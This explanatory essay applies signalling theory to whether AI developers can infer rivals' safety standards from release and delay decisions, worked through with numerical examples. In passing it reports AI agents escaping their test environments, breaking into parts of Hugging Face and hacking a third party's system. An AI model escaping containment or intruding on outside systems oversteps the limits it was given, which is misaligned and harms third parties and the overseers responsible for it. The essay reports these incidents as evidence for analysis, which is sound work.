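# Can rivals infer each other's AI safety standards from observed deployment decisions?

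## What a rival sees and what it wants to know

Companies that build advanced AI systems watch each other's releases closely, partly to learn how much danger a competitor will accept before it ships a product. They cannot look this up, so they have to infer it from what the competitor does. Signalling theory, a branch of economics and game theory, covers how one party can learn a hidden trait of another from its public actions, and when those actions reveal nothing.

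Suppose a company announces that it will delay an autonomous agent, an AI system that carries out long tasks with little human supervision. A competitor might conclude that the company is cautious and declined a risk others would have taken, or that the agent behaved so badly in testing that nobody would have released it. The agent might also be capable enough to create dangers that the competitor's weaker systems do not. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, slowed work on its unreleased model Astra in August 2026. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reported facts that fit each explanation: a safety researcher's pride in "erring on the side of caution", a run of escapes by OpenAI's agents from their test environments, and a capability level that might be the highest on the company's own scale.

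The competitor cares because its willingness to slow down may depend on the answer. Brundage, in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, argues that developers who lack evidence of each other's precautions will cut corners for fear of falling behind. Anthropic, OpenAI's close competitor, gave a similar reason in February 2026 when it withdrew a commitment to pause training under certain conditions. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards.

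### The safety standard as a threshold

A developer's safety standard is the highest estimated risk at which it would deploy a system. Older industries write such limits down. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites American aviation, where the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in ten thousand per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million.

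A developer deploys a system if its estimated risk with safeguards in place, *r*, is no greater than the developer's standard, *t*. Suppose a strict developer accepts at most a 1 per cent chance of a serious accident in the first year, and a lax developer accepts up to 5 per cent. The strict developer will still release an agent whose estimated risk is 0.5 per cent, and the lax developer will still hold back one whose estimated risk is 8 per cent. A product's safety and its maker's strictness are therefore different things. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the same separation in ordinary risk management, where an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk while planning and estimates the likelihood and consequences of harm at a later stage.

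A more capable system can do more damage, which raises *r* but doesn't change *t*. The two are easy to confuse because AI companies tend to write their safety policies in terms of capability. Koessler and colleagues found in 2024 that companies had defined which models were too risky to release by what the models could do, and did not appear to have clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), for example, a model reaches the "Critical" level if, among other things, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help. An outsider who reads this learns what triggers extra precautions, but not what probability of disaster OpenAI would accept after taking them.

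A developer's standard is also distinct from what the developer says about itself. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, argues that explicit ethical commitments cannot on their own signal ethical intent, and come to do so only where they reliably accompany ethical conduct. Even a sincere developer can mislead, since *r* is only an estimate. Koessler and colleagues warn that a formal risk threshold gives a company an incentive to produce artificially low estimates. A company with a strict threshold and artificially low estimates would release much the same systems as a company with a lax threshold.

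### What outsiders can and cannot observe

A release is the easiest decision to see, and a competitor can usually buy access to the product and test it. Outsiders notice a delay only if the company has announced a schedule, explains the delay, or has a leak. For example, NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) credits the Wall Street Journal with first reporting that OpenAI was holding back a version called GPT-6.1 Astra. A cancellation looks like a delay until somebody announces it, and a company that quietly drops a project may never announce it.

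Restricted access gives rivals more evidence. DGI's *The Deferral Trap* recounts that in April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected technology partners access to its model Claude Mythos Preview and published a 244-page system card, a report on the model and its tests. That same month, CSET's *'Too Dangerous to Release' Is Becoming AI's New Normal* (2026) described such restrictions as increasingly common among leading companies. Published tests help a rival estimate *r*, though the developer usually chooses what to publish.

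Outsiders do not see the threshold, the full internal risk estimate or the argument that settled the decision. They also see little of how a developer uses a system internally, although OpenAI notes that a model can take unauthorised, harmful actions during internal development as well as after release. A government, rather than the developer, may also have made the decision. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the US Department of Commerce had placed restrictions on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and then removed them. While a government restricts a model, its absence from the market may reflect the government's standard, and a rival may learn nothing from it about the company's.

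Rivals have to infer a developer's safety standards because even a willing developer would find it hard to open its files to them. Brundage explains that disclosing the information that would prove an AI project harmless may compromise security, privacy or intellectual property.

### Senders, types and Bayes' rule

In a signalling game, a *sender* takes an action, and a *receiver* sees it and responds. The sender has a *type*, a private characteristic that the receiver would like to know. Here the sender is the developer, the receiver is its rival, and the type is the developer's safety standard. The simplest models allow only two standards, strict and lax. The sender doesn't have to intend to communicate anything. Rosenstock points out that companies cannot choose which of their outputs others will read for ethical content, so every visible act is a potential signal.

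The receiver starts with a prior belief about the type and revises it on seeing the action. Bayes' rule says by how much. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability that a strict developer would have taken the observed action, divided by the probability that a lax one would have. Suppose the rival initially believes there is a one-in-three chance that its competitor is strict, which makes the prior odds 1 to 2, or 0.5. It then sees the competitor delay an agent. It thinks a strict developer would delay such an agent 60 per cent of the time and a lax developer 20 per cent, a ratio of 3. The posterior odds are 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, a posterior belief of 60 per cent. Now suppose the agent's faults are so obvious that even a lax developer would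 delay half the time. The ratio drops to 1.2, and the posterior belief rises only from 33 to 37.5 per cent. Even a delay that looks prudent is weak evidence of strictness if a lax developer would have been almost as likely to delay.

Those percentages depend on developers' choices, and developers know that rivals are watching. A lax developer that would profit from looking strict may delay for that reason. What the rival should believe therefore depends on how developers behave, which in turn depends on what the rival will believe.

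A *perfect Bayesian equilibrium* resolves this circle. It is a set of strategies and beliefs in which no type of sender could do better by acting differently, given how the receiver responds, and the receiver could not do better by responding differently, given its beliefs. Those beliefs must also agree with Bayes' rule, given what each type of sender does. If no type ever takes some action, Bayes' rule cannot determine what the receiver should infer from it, and the definition allows any belief about the type of a sender who takes it.

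### Spence's job market

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) gives the classic example. An employer cannot tell how productive an applicant is before hiring. Suppose half the applicants produce 1 unit of value and half produce 2. Applicants can acquire education, which in this model does not make them more productive. An amount *y* of education takes money and effort worth *y* from a less productive applicant, but only *y*/2 from a more productive one. The employer pays each applicant what it expects that applicant to produce.

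Suppose the employer believes that applicants with at least 1.5 units of education are the more productive type and that the rest are not. It pays 2 to those who reach this threshold and 1 to everybody else. A less productive applicant who studied that long would keep 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, and so does better to skip school and take 1. A more productive applicant who studies keeps 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, and so does better to study. The employer's belief is therefore correct, and the result is a *separating equilibrium*, in which the two types act differently and their actions reveal their type. Any threshold between 1 and 2 would separate them, because less productive applicants would also study to reach one below 1, and more productive applicants would not study enough to reach one above 2.

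The same people, costs and bar of 1.5 can produce a different outcome if one belief changes. Suppose the employer now assumes that applicants without education are an ordinary mixture of both types, and pays them the average, 1.5. A more productive applicant gets 1.5 without studying but nets only 1.25 with it, so nobody studies. The uneducated applicants are then an ordinary mixture, as the employer assumed, and its view of educated applicants is never contradicted because it never meets any. This is a *pooling equilibrium*, in which all types act alike and the action reveals nothing. *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games* (2026) gives the general condition for a simplified version of the model, which is that both outcomes are possible when the extra pay for the signal lies between what the signal costs the able and what it costs the less able. Whether an action is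 informative therefore depends on what receivers expect as well as on costs.

Pooling can also happen when everyone pays for some schooling. If the employer assumes that anyone without a modest amount, up to 0.5 units with these numbers, is less productive, then everyone gets that amount and the employer can't use it to tell workers apart. A safety document that every AI developer publishes could work the same way.

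In a *semi-separating equilibrium* one type sometimes imitates the other. Spence does not work through this case, but it is possible with his numbers. If the bar is 0.75 and one in three of the less productive applicants studies, then three of every four educated applicants are of the more productive type, and the employer pays the educated 1.75. A less productive applicant nets 1 either way, so has no reason to prefer either choice. Education raises the employer's belief that an applicant is of the more productive type from 50 to only 75 per cent. The proportion of imitators is not arbitrary, because if more of them studied, the wage for education would fall and they would do better not to study.

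A signal can separate those who have a trait from those who lack it only if it is easier to send for those who have it. Spence adds that this condition is not sufficient. If education came only in blocks of one unit or three, one unit would be too little to tell more productive workers from less productive ones, and three would be more than the more productive workers found worthwhile. Deployment decisions also come in rough blocks, since a company cannot set a delay to exactly the length that would distinguish it. Spence also observes that the difficulty of sending a signal may correlate with one trait and not another. If delay is easy mainly for developers with a comfortable lead, it signals the lead, and a rival would be wrong to read it as evidence of a strict safety standard.

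Spence's job market differs from AI development in two ways. His applicants are numerous and seldom in the market, so he assumes they do not invest in a reputation, whereas a handful of AI developers repeatedly release systems in front of the same observers. His employer also eventually learns how productive each worker is, which corrects mistaken beliefs, but an AI developer may never learn what risk a rival would have accepted, so a mistaken belief about it can last for years.

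### Companies and states

Governments also send and read these signals, but under different pressures. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes in a brief on costly signals that AI companies may have interests at odds with those of their home countries and may assess the costs of a signal differently from governments. A company that delays a product loses revenue, whereas a government that holds back a weapon loses military advantage and has voters and allies to satisfy. A government's type is also less stable than in the models. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, call this the type shift problem: decision-makers can be replaced or change their aims, so a signal that would be credible from a sender with a fixed type may fail. A new chief executive could have the same effect on a company, though companies make deployment decisions often enough for observers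 to notice the change.

Companies can try out a competitor's product and hire people who worked on it. Governments have intelligence services and satellites, which are better at locating a data centre than at revealing how much risk its owner tolerates. Governments may also mistake a company's signal for one from its home state. Patell and Guest cite research on Chinese military writing about AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that surpassed human players at the board game Go. The military researchers treated the private firm's abilities as an extension of American state power. A foreign ministry may therefore interpret a company's announcement that it is withholding a dangerous model as information about the United States. Governments' misreadings can also do far more harm. A company that misjudges a competitor may lose customers or cut corners, while Patell and Guest worry about a state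 so alarmed by a rival's AI that it considers a preventive attack.

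## How much one release or one delay reveals

The simplest case to study is a developer that ignores how its decisions look to others. It deploys every system whose estimated risk is within its standard and never delays a product to look responsible. Even in this case, a rival may learn a great deal or almost nothing from one decision, depending on what else the rival knows.

### Bracketing the standard

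Suppose a developer scores its agents on a ten-point scale of risk and a rival knows the scores. The developer has released agents that scored 2 and 5 and withheld one that scored 8. Its standard, meaning the highest score it will release, must be at least 5 and below 8. The release at 2 adds nothing once the rival knows about the release at 5. A further decision narrows this range only if the new agent scores between 5 and 8, so a rival learns most from decisions about borderline systems and very little when a developer withholds an extremely risky one.

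US regulators' decisions on carcinogens form a bracket of this kind. *Cancer risk management* (Travis, Richter and colleagues, 1987) reviewed 132 decisions by federal agencies on whether to regulate a carcinogen. The agencies acted on every chemical that gave the most exposed people more than a four-in-1,000 chance of developing cancer over a lifetime, and almost never acted on the smallest risks. Between these levels, they regulated a chemical if doing so cost less than about $2 million per life saved, although the data on this point covered only 23 chemicals. AI developers may have a similar middle zone, in which they accept more risk from products they expect to be more profitable. Their standard would then be a range, and observing more decisions would never narrow the bracket to a single point.

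Travis and colleagues could do this because the agencies' risk estimates were public. They used those estimates without adjustment, although the agencies' methods probably overstated the danger, because an official's tolerance for risk can be inferred from a decision only in relation to the estimate the official had at the time. A rival likewise needs the developer's own estimate, whether or not it is accurate, but seldom gets it. When OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, its head of safety systems said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. She gave no figure for the model or for the bar. Andrea Baronchelli, a complexity scientist quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, observed that the information released did not show how likely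 the model was to cause harm. OpenAI may well have recorded such an estimate, since risk-management standards, as Ziosi and colleagues note, require organisations to record and review the results of their assessments.

A rival without the developer's scores can use its own or those of outside testers, but this makes the bracket less precise. If the rival's scores may differ from the developer's by up to 2 points either way, the developer may have scored the released agent as low as 3 and the withheld one as high as 10, so the bracket widens from 5–8 to 3–10. The upper end is usually less certain than the lower, because the rival cannot test a withheld system.

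The developer's tests are noisy too. OpenAI slowed Astra in August 2026 because, in the words Constantin quotes, it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities. Two developers might both have a standard of 6, the highest risk they will accept, and tests that put an agent's risk somewhere between 3 and 9, with 5 as the best guess. The one that acts on its best guess releases the agent, and the one that acts on the worst plausible figure withholds it. A rival would think the second had a lower standard, but the two differ only in how they treat uncertainty.

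Some delays simply give a developer time to gather better information. According to the OECD's *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2025), OpenAI indefinitely postponed a model it had planned to let anyone download, citing the need for more safety tests. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, pointed out that a company cannot take back a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, once it has released them. Extra testing is worth more before an irreversible step, even to a developer that tolerates a lot of risk. A delay to a downloadable model is therefore weaker evidence of strictness than an equal delay to a product the company could switch off after release.

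The bracket also assumes that the standard does not change between decisions. *Silent Revision* (2026) documents changes that developers made to their safety frameworks without disclosing them. xAI, for instance, once required a dishonesty rate below 50% on a test called MASK for deployment. Its later wording refers more generally to acceptance criteria for "systemic" risks, with a margin of security. OpenAI was openly rewriting its own framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Such rewording may, but need not, change the standard itself. If a developer's standard fell from 9 to 3 between the release at 5 and the withholding at 8, the bracket of 5 to 8 would contain neither value.

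### Decisions without risk scores

A rival usually sees only whether a competitor released or withheld a model. It can still learn from this if it has some idea how often strict and lax developers withhold models. Suppose a strict developer withholds 40 per cent of its models and a lax one 10 per cent, and the rival initially thinks its competitor is equally likely to be either. All the percentages here are illustrative.

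A strict developer is four times as likely to withhold a model, so a single withholding raises the odds of strictness from 1 to 4 and the belief in strictness from 0.5 to 0.8. A single release has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.9, or two-thirds, and lowers the belief only to 0.4. Three releases in a row lower the odds to 8/27 and the belief to about 0.23. If the developer withholds one model and releases three, the belief ends at 0.54, close to the initial 0.5.

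Withholding changes the rival's estimate more than a release does because it is rarer. Both types of company release most of what they build, so the rival already largely expects a release. Weighted by their probabilities, the upward and downward changes must cancel out. In this example, the rival expects a withholding with probability 0.25 and a release with probability 0.75, so its average estimate afterward is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.5, the same as before. An observer who thinks better of a company after a delay must therefore think slightly worse of it after a release, so it is inconsistent to praise every postponement as proof of caution while treating every launch as business as usual.

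How much a release reveals depends on the withholding rates as well as their ratio. If strict developers withheld 4 per cent of models and lax ones 1 per cent, withholding a model would still raise the belief that its developer is strict to 0.8, but releasing one would lower it only to 0.49. The historical record is too short to establish the true rates. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described the August slowdown as possibly the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns.

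The arithmetic also treats each decision as independent evidence. Two decisions to withhold would then raise the rival's belief from 0.5 to 0.94. But if the second happened only because engineers had not yet fixed the fault behind the first, it adds little new information, and the belief should stay near 0.8.

### Strict developers may build safer models

The 40 per cent figure assumes that strict and lax developers build equally risky models and differ only in whether they release them. This is doubtful, because a company that tolerates little risk has good reason to spend more on safeguards, and will then have fewer models to withhold. The table shows how this changes the rival's belief that the developer is strict, starting from 0.5 and keeping the lax developer's rate at 10 per cent.

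| What the rival sees | Strict developer withholds 40% | Strict developer withholds 12% | Strict developer withholds 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One withholding | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| One release | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Three releases in a row | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.54 |

A delay is almost useless as evidence at 12 per cent, and at 5 per cent the rival should take it as a sign that the developer is lax rather than strict.

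This confound applied in August 2026, when OpenAI paused some of its work and Anthropic did not. According to Axios, Anthropic's position was that its most capable models would not require a pause if the company followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. A rival that compared only the two decisions would have concluded that OpenAI had the stricter standard. But if Anthropic was right about its safeguards, its standard could have been at least as strict as OpenAI's, and it could have continued because it faced less risk.

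The same problem arises in research on discrimination. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) models police officers who search a driver when the apparent probability of finding contraband exceeds a threshold. A researcher wants to know whether officers apply a lower threshold to one group, but sees only how often they search each group and how often they find contraband. The paper constructs two imaginary cases in which officers search 71 per cent of "red" drivers and 64 per cent of "blue" drivers, and find contraband on 39 and 44 per cent of those searched. In the first case, officers apply a lower threshold to red drivers (30 per cent, against 35 per cent for blue). In the second, they apply a lower threshold to blue drivers (25 per cent, against 30 per cent for red). The statistics are identical because guilt is easier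 to judge among the blue drivers in the second case, which changes how many of them exceed the threshold.

A developer's withholding rate has the same defect, since it depends on both the developer's risk threshold and how its models' risks are distributed around that threshold. Simoiu and colleagues address this by estimating thresholds and risks together, but they had data on 4.5 million traffic stops and still needed assumptions about how risk varies between groups and police departments. A rival watching an AI company sees only a few important decisions a year, so it will learn more by investigating why the company held back a particular system than by counting how often it holds systems back.

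### Other reasons for a delay

Companies postpone products for many reasons unrelated to risk. Suppose ordinary business trouble independently holds back one model in five from either developer. The strict developer now withholds 52 per cent of its models and the lax one 28 per cent, so seeing a model withheld raises the rival's belief that its developer is strict from 0.5 to only 0.65. If further investigation establishes that risk alone would have stopped the release, that belief goes back up to 0.8.

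A shortage of working hardware can also delay a release. The Chinese company DeepSeek delayed a model in 2025 after failing to train it on Huawei's chips, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025). A developer waiting for chips will probably also ration its existing products, and will launch when capacity arrives, whether or not it has improved its safeguards. A developer waiting for safeguards should launch when they are ready, and outsiders can test whether they work. Anthropic's account of its Mythos models, which it first gave only to selected partners, fits the second pattern. When it released Fable 5 to the public in June, a senior product manager told Fortune (2026) that the timing had much to do with greater confidence in the guardrails. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later said that the company had held Mythos back for four months for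 safety, according to Constantin's *I take responsibility* (2026).

It can also be hard to tell whether a developer delayed a release out of caution or for lack of chips, because safeguards use computing power. OpenAI estimates that its system for monitoring agents adds roughly 20 per cent to the computation needed to run the models it monitors. A developer that insists on such monitoring may run short of chips as a result.

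A developer may delay a model because it performs poorly. Meta moved its Avocado model from mid-March 2026 to May at the earliest after internal tests showed it behind the best models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in reasoning, programming and writing, according to The Decoder's *Meta delays its next AI model Avocado*. Rivals can check this explanation once the model is released. If it is well ahead of its competitors, weakness probably didn't cause the delay. If its abilities have improved a lot but its safeguards haven't changed, the delay was probably commercial.

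Delays of unreliable agents are harder to interpret, because such agents are both dangerous and bad products. Albergotti (2026), in *OpenAI needs to hit pause*, argues that safety "is the product" and that OpenAI will not last long if it sells unreliable systems, so it has to stop and fix them. Baronchelli made a similar point with the example of a carmaker that knows its brakes sometimes fail. If they are right, a lax developer would delay such an agent too, so the delay barely helps a rival tell lax developers from strict ones. A rival learns more when a company gives up sales to prevent harm to people who are not its customers. An agent that deletes its owner's files will lose its maker sales, but one that does exactly what its owner asks, including breaking into somebody else's network, might sell very well, so a decision to withhold it is better evidence of the developer's standard.

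Lawyers and officials can also hold up a release. The clearest sign of this is a company selling a model in one country and withholding it in another. The model's risk is much the same in both places, so the law is a more likely cause. Several companies stopping at once after a new rule would also suggest that the law was responsible. But rivals may be unable to check the cause. Axios noted in August 2026 that both OpenAI and Anthropic had to deal with a voluntary federal review whose details were not public.

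A company may also choose a date to keep bad news away from a share offering or to save a launch for a large audience, so a rival should ask whether the date suited the company. OpenAI announced the GPT-6.1 delay on the eve of its annual developer conference. That was an awkward time to be without a new model, which counts against launch timing as the cause. But Beaumont also reports that AI executives were due to meet President Trump on the day of the conference, with the industry under pressure over how people can abuse its models, so the timing was rather good for that meeting.

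When a developer delays a model before training begins, there is no finished model whose risk anyone could compare with a standard. Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next major model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports Amodei's statement that no specific incident had prompted the decision and that the company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. If the statement is accurate, it rules out the explanation that a badly behaved model caused the delay. Anthropic also said that it was moving more than 100 technical employees onto projects that include alignment. Competitors who recruit from the same small pool of researchers may be able to find out whether it did.

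### Other reasons for a release

Releases can have innocent explanations too, most commonly that the system is safe, so a rival should test the product before judging its maker. The release is evidence of a high tolerance for risk only if those tests find serious dangers.

Even then, the developer may not have known how dangerous its system was. In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI's models appeared to have already reached the level of danger that its policies call "critical". OpenAI had pledged to pause development at that level until it had better controls. A company that continues past its own limit may tolerate more risk than it admits, or it may have misjudged the danger. What it does next helps a rival tell which explanation is right. A developer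 that underestimated a danger will restrict the system soon after learning of it, while one that knew and accepted the risk will change nothing unless outsiders force it to. A decision made just after bad news is therefore unusually informative, because the rival can be fairly sure what the developer knew at the time.

Competitive pressure is harder for the theory to account for, because a developer that would normally accept a risk of 3 may accept 6 when a competitor has just launched a better product. The evidence for this would be a release within days of the competitor's, shortened testing, and more cautious behaviour by the same company when it was ahead. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that the length and robustness of the developers' slowdowns would depend partly on market pressures. A rival might care more about the standard its competitor applies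 in a race than the one it applies in calm conditions, in which case it should study releases made under pressure.

### Accidents

Accidents eventually reflect the risks that a developer takes, but rivals who relied on them instead of on deployment decisions would wait a long time. Consider the strict developer described earlier, which accepts at most a 1 per cent chance of a serious accident in a system's first year, and the lax one, which accepts 5 per cent. If both release systems exactly at their limits, observing one system get through its first year without an accident gives a likelihood ratio of 0.99/0.95, which raises the belief in strictness from 0.5 to 0.51. It would take 34 such systems in a row to reach the 0.8 that a single withholding produced in the earlier example.

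An accident is much stronger evidence and would cut the belief to about 0.17. But even the lax developer has only one accident for every twenty systems, and a rival that waits for one learns from it only after the damage is done. Most releases are also safer than the limit, which brings the accident rates of the two types closer together. And developers with the same standard can have different accident rates. Two developers may both refuse any risk above 5 per cent, but if one builds systems with a risk of 0.5 per cent and the other builds systems with a risk of 4 per cent, the second will have eight times as many accidents.

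The smaller incidents of 2026 were more frequent, but so many companies had them that they reveal little about how the companies differ. The Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta among the developers whose systems were involved in security incidents. Meta's model hacked a third party's system after an independent testing company had misconfigured the model's internet access, so a rival learns more from the incident about the testing company than about how much risk Meta accepts. The number of reported incidents also depends on how hard a company looks for them. In August, OpenAI began monitoring every use of Astra with tools, and a developer that watches its agents that closely will find misbehaviour that a careless one would miss. If it also publishes what it finds, it may report more incidents than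 a less strict company.

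## When holding a system back separates strict from lax developers

AI companies know that rivals, regulators and customers are watching them, and strict and lax developers both benefit from looking careful. A delay therefore proves that a developer is strict only if delaying is worthwhile for a strict developer but would not be for a lax one trying to look strict.

### The condition for separation

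Let *B* be what a developer gains if observers are certain it is strict rather than certain it is lax. Suppose observers treat every delay as proof of strictness and every release as proof of laxity. The strict developer then delays if *B* is greater than its cost of delaying, and the lax developer releases if *B* is less than its own cost. The two types separate when both conditions hold:

cost to the strict developer < *B* < cost to the lax developer

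Delaying a system can cost a strict developer less than a lax one even if both lose the same sales. Suppose a delay loses each of them 10 units of profit. The strict developer values the avoided harm at 7 and the lax one at 2, so their net costs are 3 and 8. Because both net costs are above zero, neither developer would delay this system if no one could observe the decision. The system is within both developers' safety standards, though it is closer to the strict one's limit.

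Reputation complicates the bracketing described earlier, because a developer that cares about it may hold back an agent it would otherwise release. Its true standard may therefore be higher than the decision suggests.

An expense that is the same for both developers can separate them only if they place different values on being believed. If an outside inspection costs either developer 6 and has no other effect, both will buy it when *B* is 10 and neither will when *B* is 4. A strict developer might value being believed at 10 because it expects to benefit from the trust for years, and a lax one at 4 because it expects an accident to expose it. If those values were reversed, only the lax developer would want to pay for the inspection, and observers who understood this would not take it as a sign of strictness.

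The condition can also fail because the reward is too small. Rosenstock describes beneficial AI development as a possible collective action problem, in which even well-intentioned companies cannot afford better practices. If *B* were 2, the strict developer in this example would not delay either, and rivals would learn nothing about its standard from its release.

### One example, three outcomes

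The costs are still 3 and 8, and the rival initially assigns a probability of one half to the developer being strict. The developer's reward is *B* times the rival's posterior probability that the developer is strict.

If *B* is 5, the types can separate. If a delay fully convinces the rival that the developer is strict, a strict developer gets 5 − 3 = 2 by delaying, more than the zero it would get by releasing. A lax developer would get 5 − 8 = −3 by delaying, so it releases. The rival can then infer the developer's type with certainty from its decision.

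If *B* is 10, a fully convincing delay would give the lax developer a net gain of 2, so it has a reason to imitate the strict one. But if it always delayed, the rival's belief that the developer is strict would stay at one half after a delay. That belief is worth only 5, so the lax developer would lose 3. In equilibrium, the lax developer delays a quarter of the time. Of four strict and four lax developers, all the strict ones and one of the lax ones would delay, so four out of five delays come from strict developers and the rival's belief after a delay is 0.8. The reward for delaying is then 8, which equals what the lax developer gives up by delaying, so it has no reason to prefer either choice.

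If *B* is 20, a developer gains 10 even when the rival believes there is only a one-half chance that it is strict. A lax developer loses less than that by delaying, so both types always delay and the rival learns nothing about which type it faces.

| *B* | Share of lax developers that delay | Belief in strictness after a delay |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | 1.00 |
| 10 | 25% | 0.80 |
| 12 | 50% | 0.67 |
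| 14 | 75% | 0.57 |
| 16 or more | 100% | 0.50 |

Once *B*, the reward for a reputation for caution, is large enough to tempt lax developers to delay, further increases make a delay weaker evidence of a strict safety standard. Delays also become more common as *B* rises, even though no developer's standard has changed, so a wave of postponements across the industry may only mean that looking careful has become more profitable.

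When a company delays a system, a rival should therefore ask what the company stood to gain from looking careful. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) noted that Anthropic rose to the top of Apple's App Store download charts in the days after it stood up to the Pentagon. That dispute concerned military uses of Claude rather than a delayed product, and the publicity alone may have attracted some users. Still, competitors could see that restraint might bring in customers, which gives a lax developer a reason to imitate it.

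When a short delay reveals little about a developer's standards, a strict developer can sometimes still set itself apart by delaying longer. Suppose each quarter of waiting reduces the strict developer's payoff by 3 and the lax developer's by 8. With *B* at 20, a delay of two and a half quarters would reduce the lax developer's payoff by 20, so it would gain nothing by imitating the strict one. The strict developer would lose 7.5 and keep 12.5, compared with the 7 it keeps when both types delay for one quarter.

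How long a strict developer must wait to prove itself depends on how easily a lax one can wait too. Vaccari (2026), in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, studies the same effect among job applicants who use AI to write their applications. When AI makes imitation easier, stronger applicants must produce more to show their ability, and this extra effort can outweigh what the AI saves. In the example, if the lax developer lost only 4 a quarter by waiting, the strict one would have to wait five quarters, losing 15 in total. A lax developer might lose that little if it had patient customers or another successful product on sale.

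### Beliefs about actions nobody takes

When *B* is 20 and everyone delays, the rival never sees a release, but the outcome still depends on what it would infer from one. A lax developer that delays gets 10 − 8 = 2. If the rival would believe that a developer who released had more than a 10 per cent chance of being strict, the lax developer would get more than 2 by releasing and would stop delaying.

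The same kind of belief can keep a strict developer from delaying. When *B* is 5, one equilibrium separates the two types, and in another everyone releases. In the second, a release leaves the rival's belief at one half, which is worth 2.5 to the developer. A strict developer that delayed would end up with at most 2, even if the delay fully convinced the rival that it was strict, so it releases.

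Theorists rule out some of these outcomes by asking which type would have more reason to take the unexpected action. Vaccari uses a version called the D1 test. Suppose *B* is 10 and everyone releases, which leaves each developer with 5. Delaying could never leave a lax developer with more than 2, so only a strict developer could gain from a surprise delay, and the rival should infer that a developer who delays is strict. Given that inference, a strict developer would delay because it would end up with 7 instead of 5, so the equilibrium in which everyone releases fails the test.

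When *B* is 20, the outcome in which everyone delays passes. A lax developer would benefit from a release if the rival put the probability that it is strict above 0.1, while a strict developer would benefit only if that probability were above 0.35. The rival therefore has good reason to attribute a surprise release to a lax developer.

### Four kinds of cost

Signals also differ in when the sender incurs the cost and whether its later conduct changes it. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways for state leaders to make their intentions credible. They can sink costs, for example by mobilising troops, or tie their hands by creating a penalty they will suffer only if they fail to follow through. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, added instalment costs, which the sender incurs later whatever it does, and reducible costs, which it incurs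 at once but can offset by acting as it said it would.

A developer incurs a sunk cost when it scraps a finished training run or pays for months of outside testing before a launch. A lax developer can spend the same money, so sunk costs can distinguish strict developers from lax ones only if strict developers value trust more or the precautions cost them less, perhaps because they would have run most of the tests anyway.

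A company can commit itself by publicly promising, for example, not to release an agent until outside testers have failed to make it break into other people's networks. Suppose that breaking the promise would cost the company 20 in lost customers and staff, and that a strict developer expects to break it 5 per cent of the time and a lax one 50 per cent. The promise then has an expected cost of 1 for the strict developer and 10 for the lax one, so it separates them if *B* is between 1 and 10. This works only if someone imposes the penalty. The lax developer might also make the promise and keep it, giving up the profit from an early release to avoid the penalty. Its product would then be safer, but the rival would learn nothing about its standard from the promise.

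Quek illustrates instalment costs with an American nuclear base abroad, where the construction cost is sunk and the upkeep is paid in instalments. An AI company that commits itself to monitoring every agent it runs takes on a similar expense, and one that keeps a product off the market loses revenue every month. But a company that announces a six-month delay has lost almost nothing on the day of the announcement and can still change its mind. A lax developer could imitate the first few months and launch as soon as it had the investment or favourable regulation it wanted. Instalments can separate the two types if only the strict developer keeps paying after that point.

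Reducible costs are less familiar. A government that builds bomb shelters pays for them immediately, but they would reduce its losses in a later war, so they make its threats more believable. Quek gives the example of President Kennedy evacuating the families of American personnel from the naval base at Guantánamo during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Soviet intelligence also reported an order for American hospitals to prepare for casualties, one of the key reports that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, received just before he proposed a peaceful settlement.

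A developer could create a reducible cost by depositing money with a trustee, which would return it only if the developer's systems passed agreed tests before release. A strict developer would expect to get the deposit back and a lax one would expect to lose it, so a deposit of the same size can separate them. CSET's example of a reducible cost is investment in more interpretable AI models, whose workings people can understand. That investment is worth more to a developer that intends to check its systems carefully than to one that will release them regardless.

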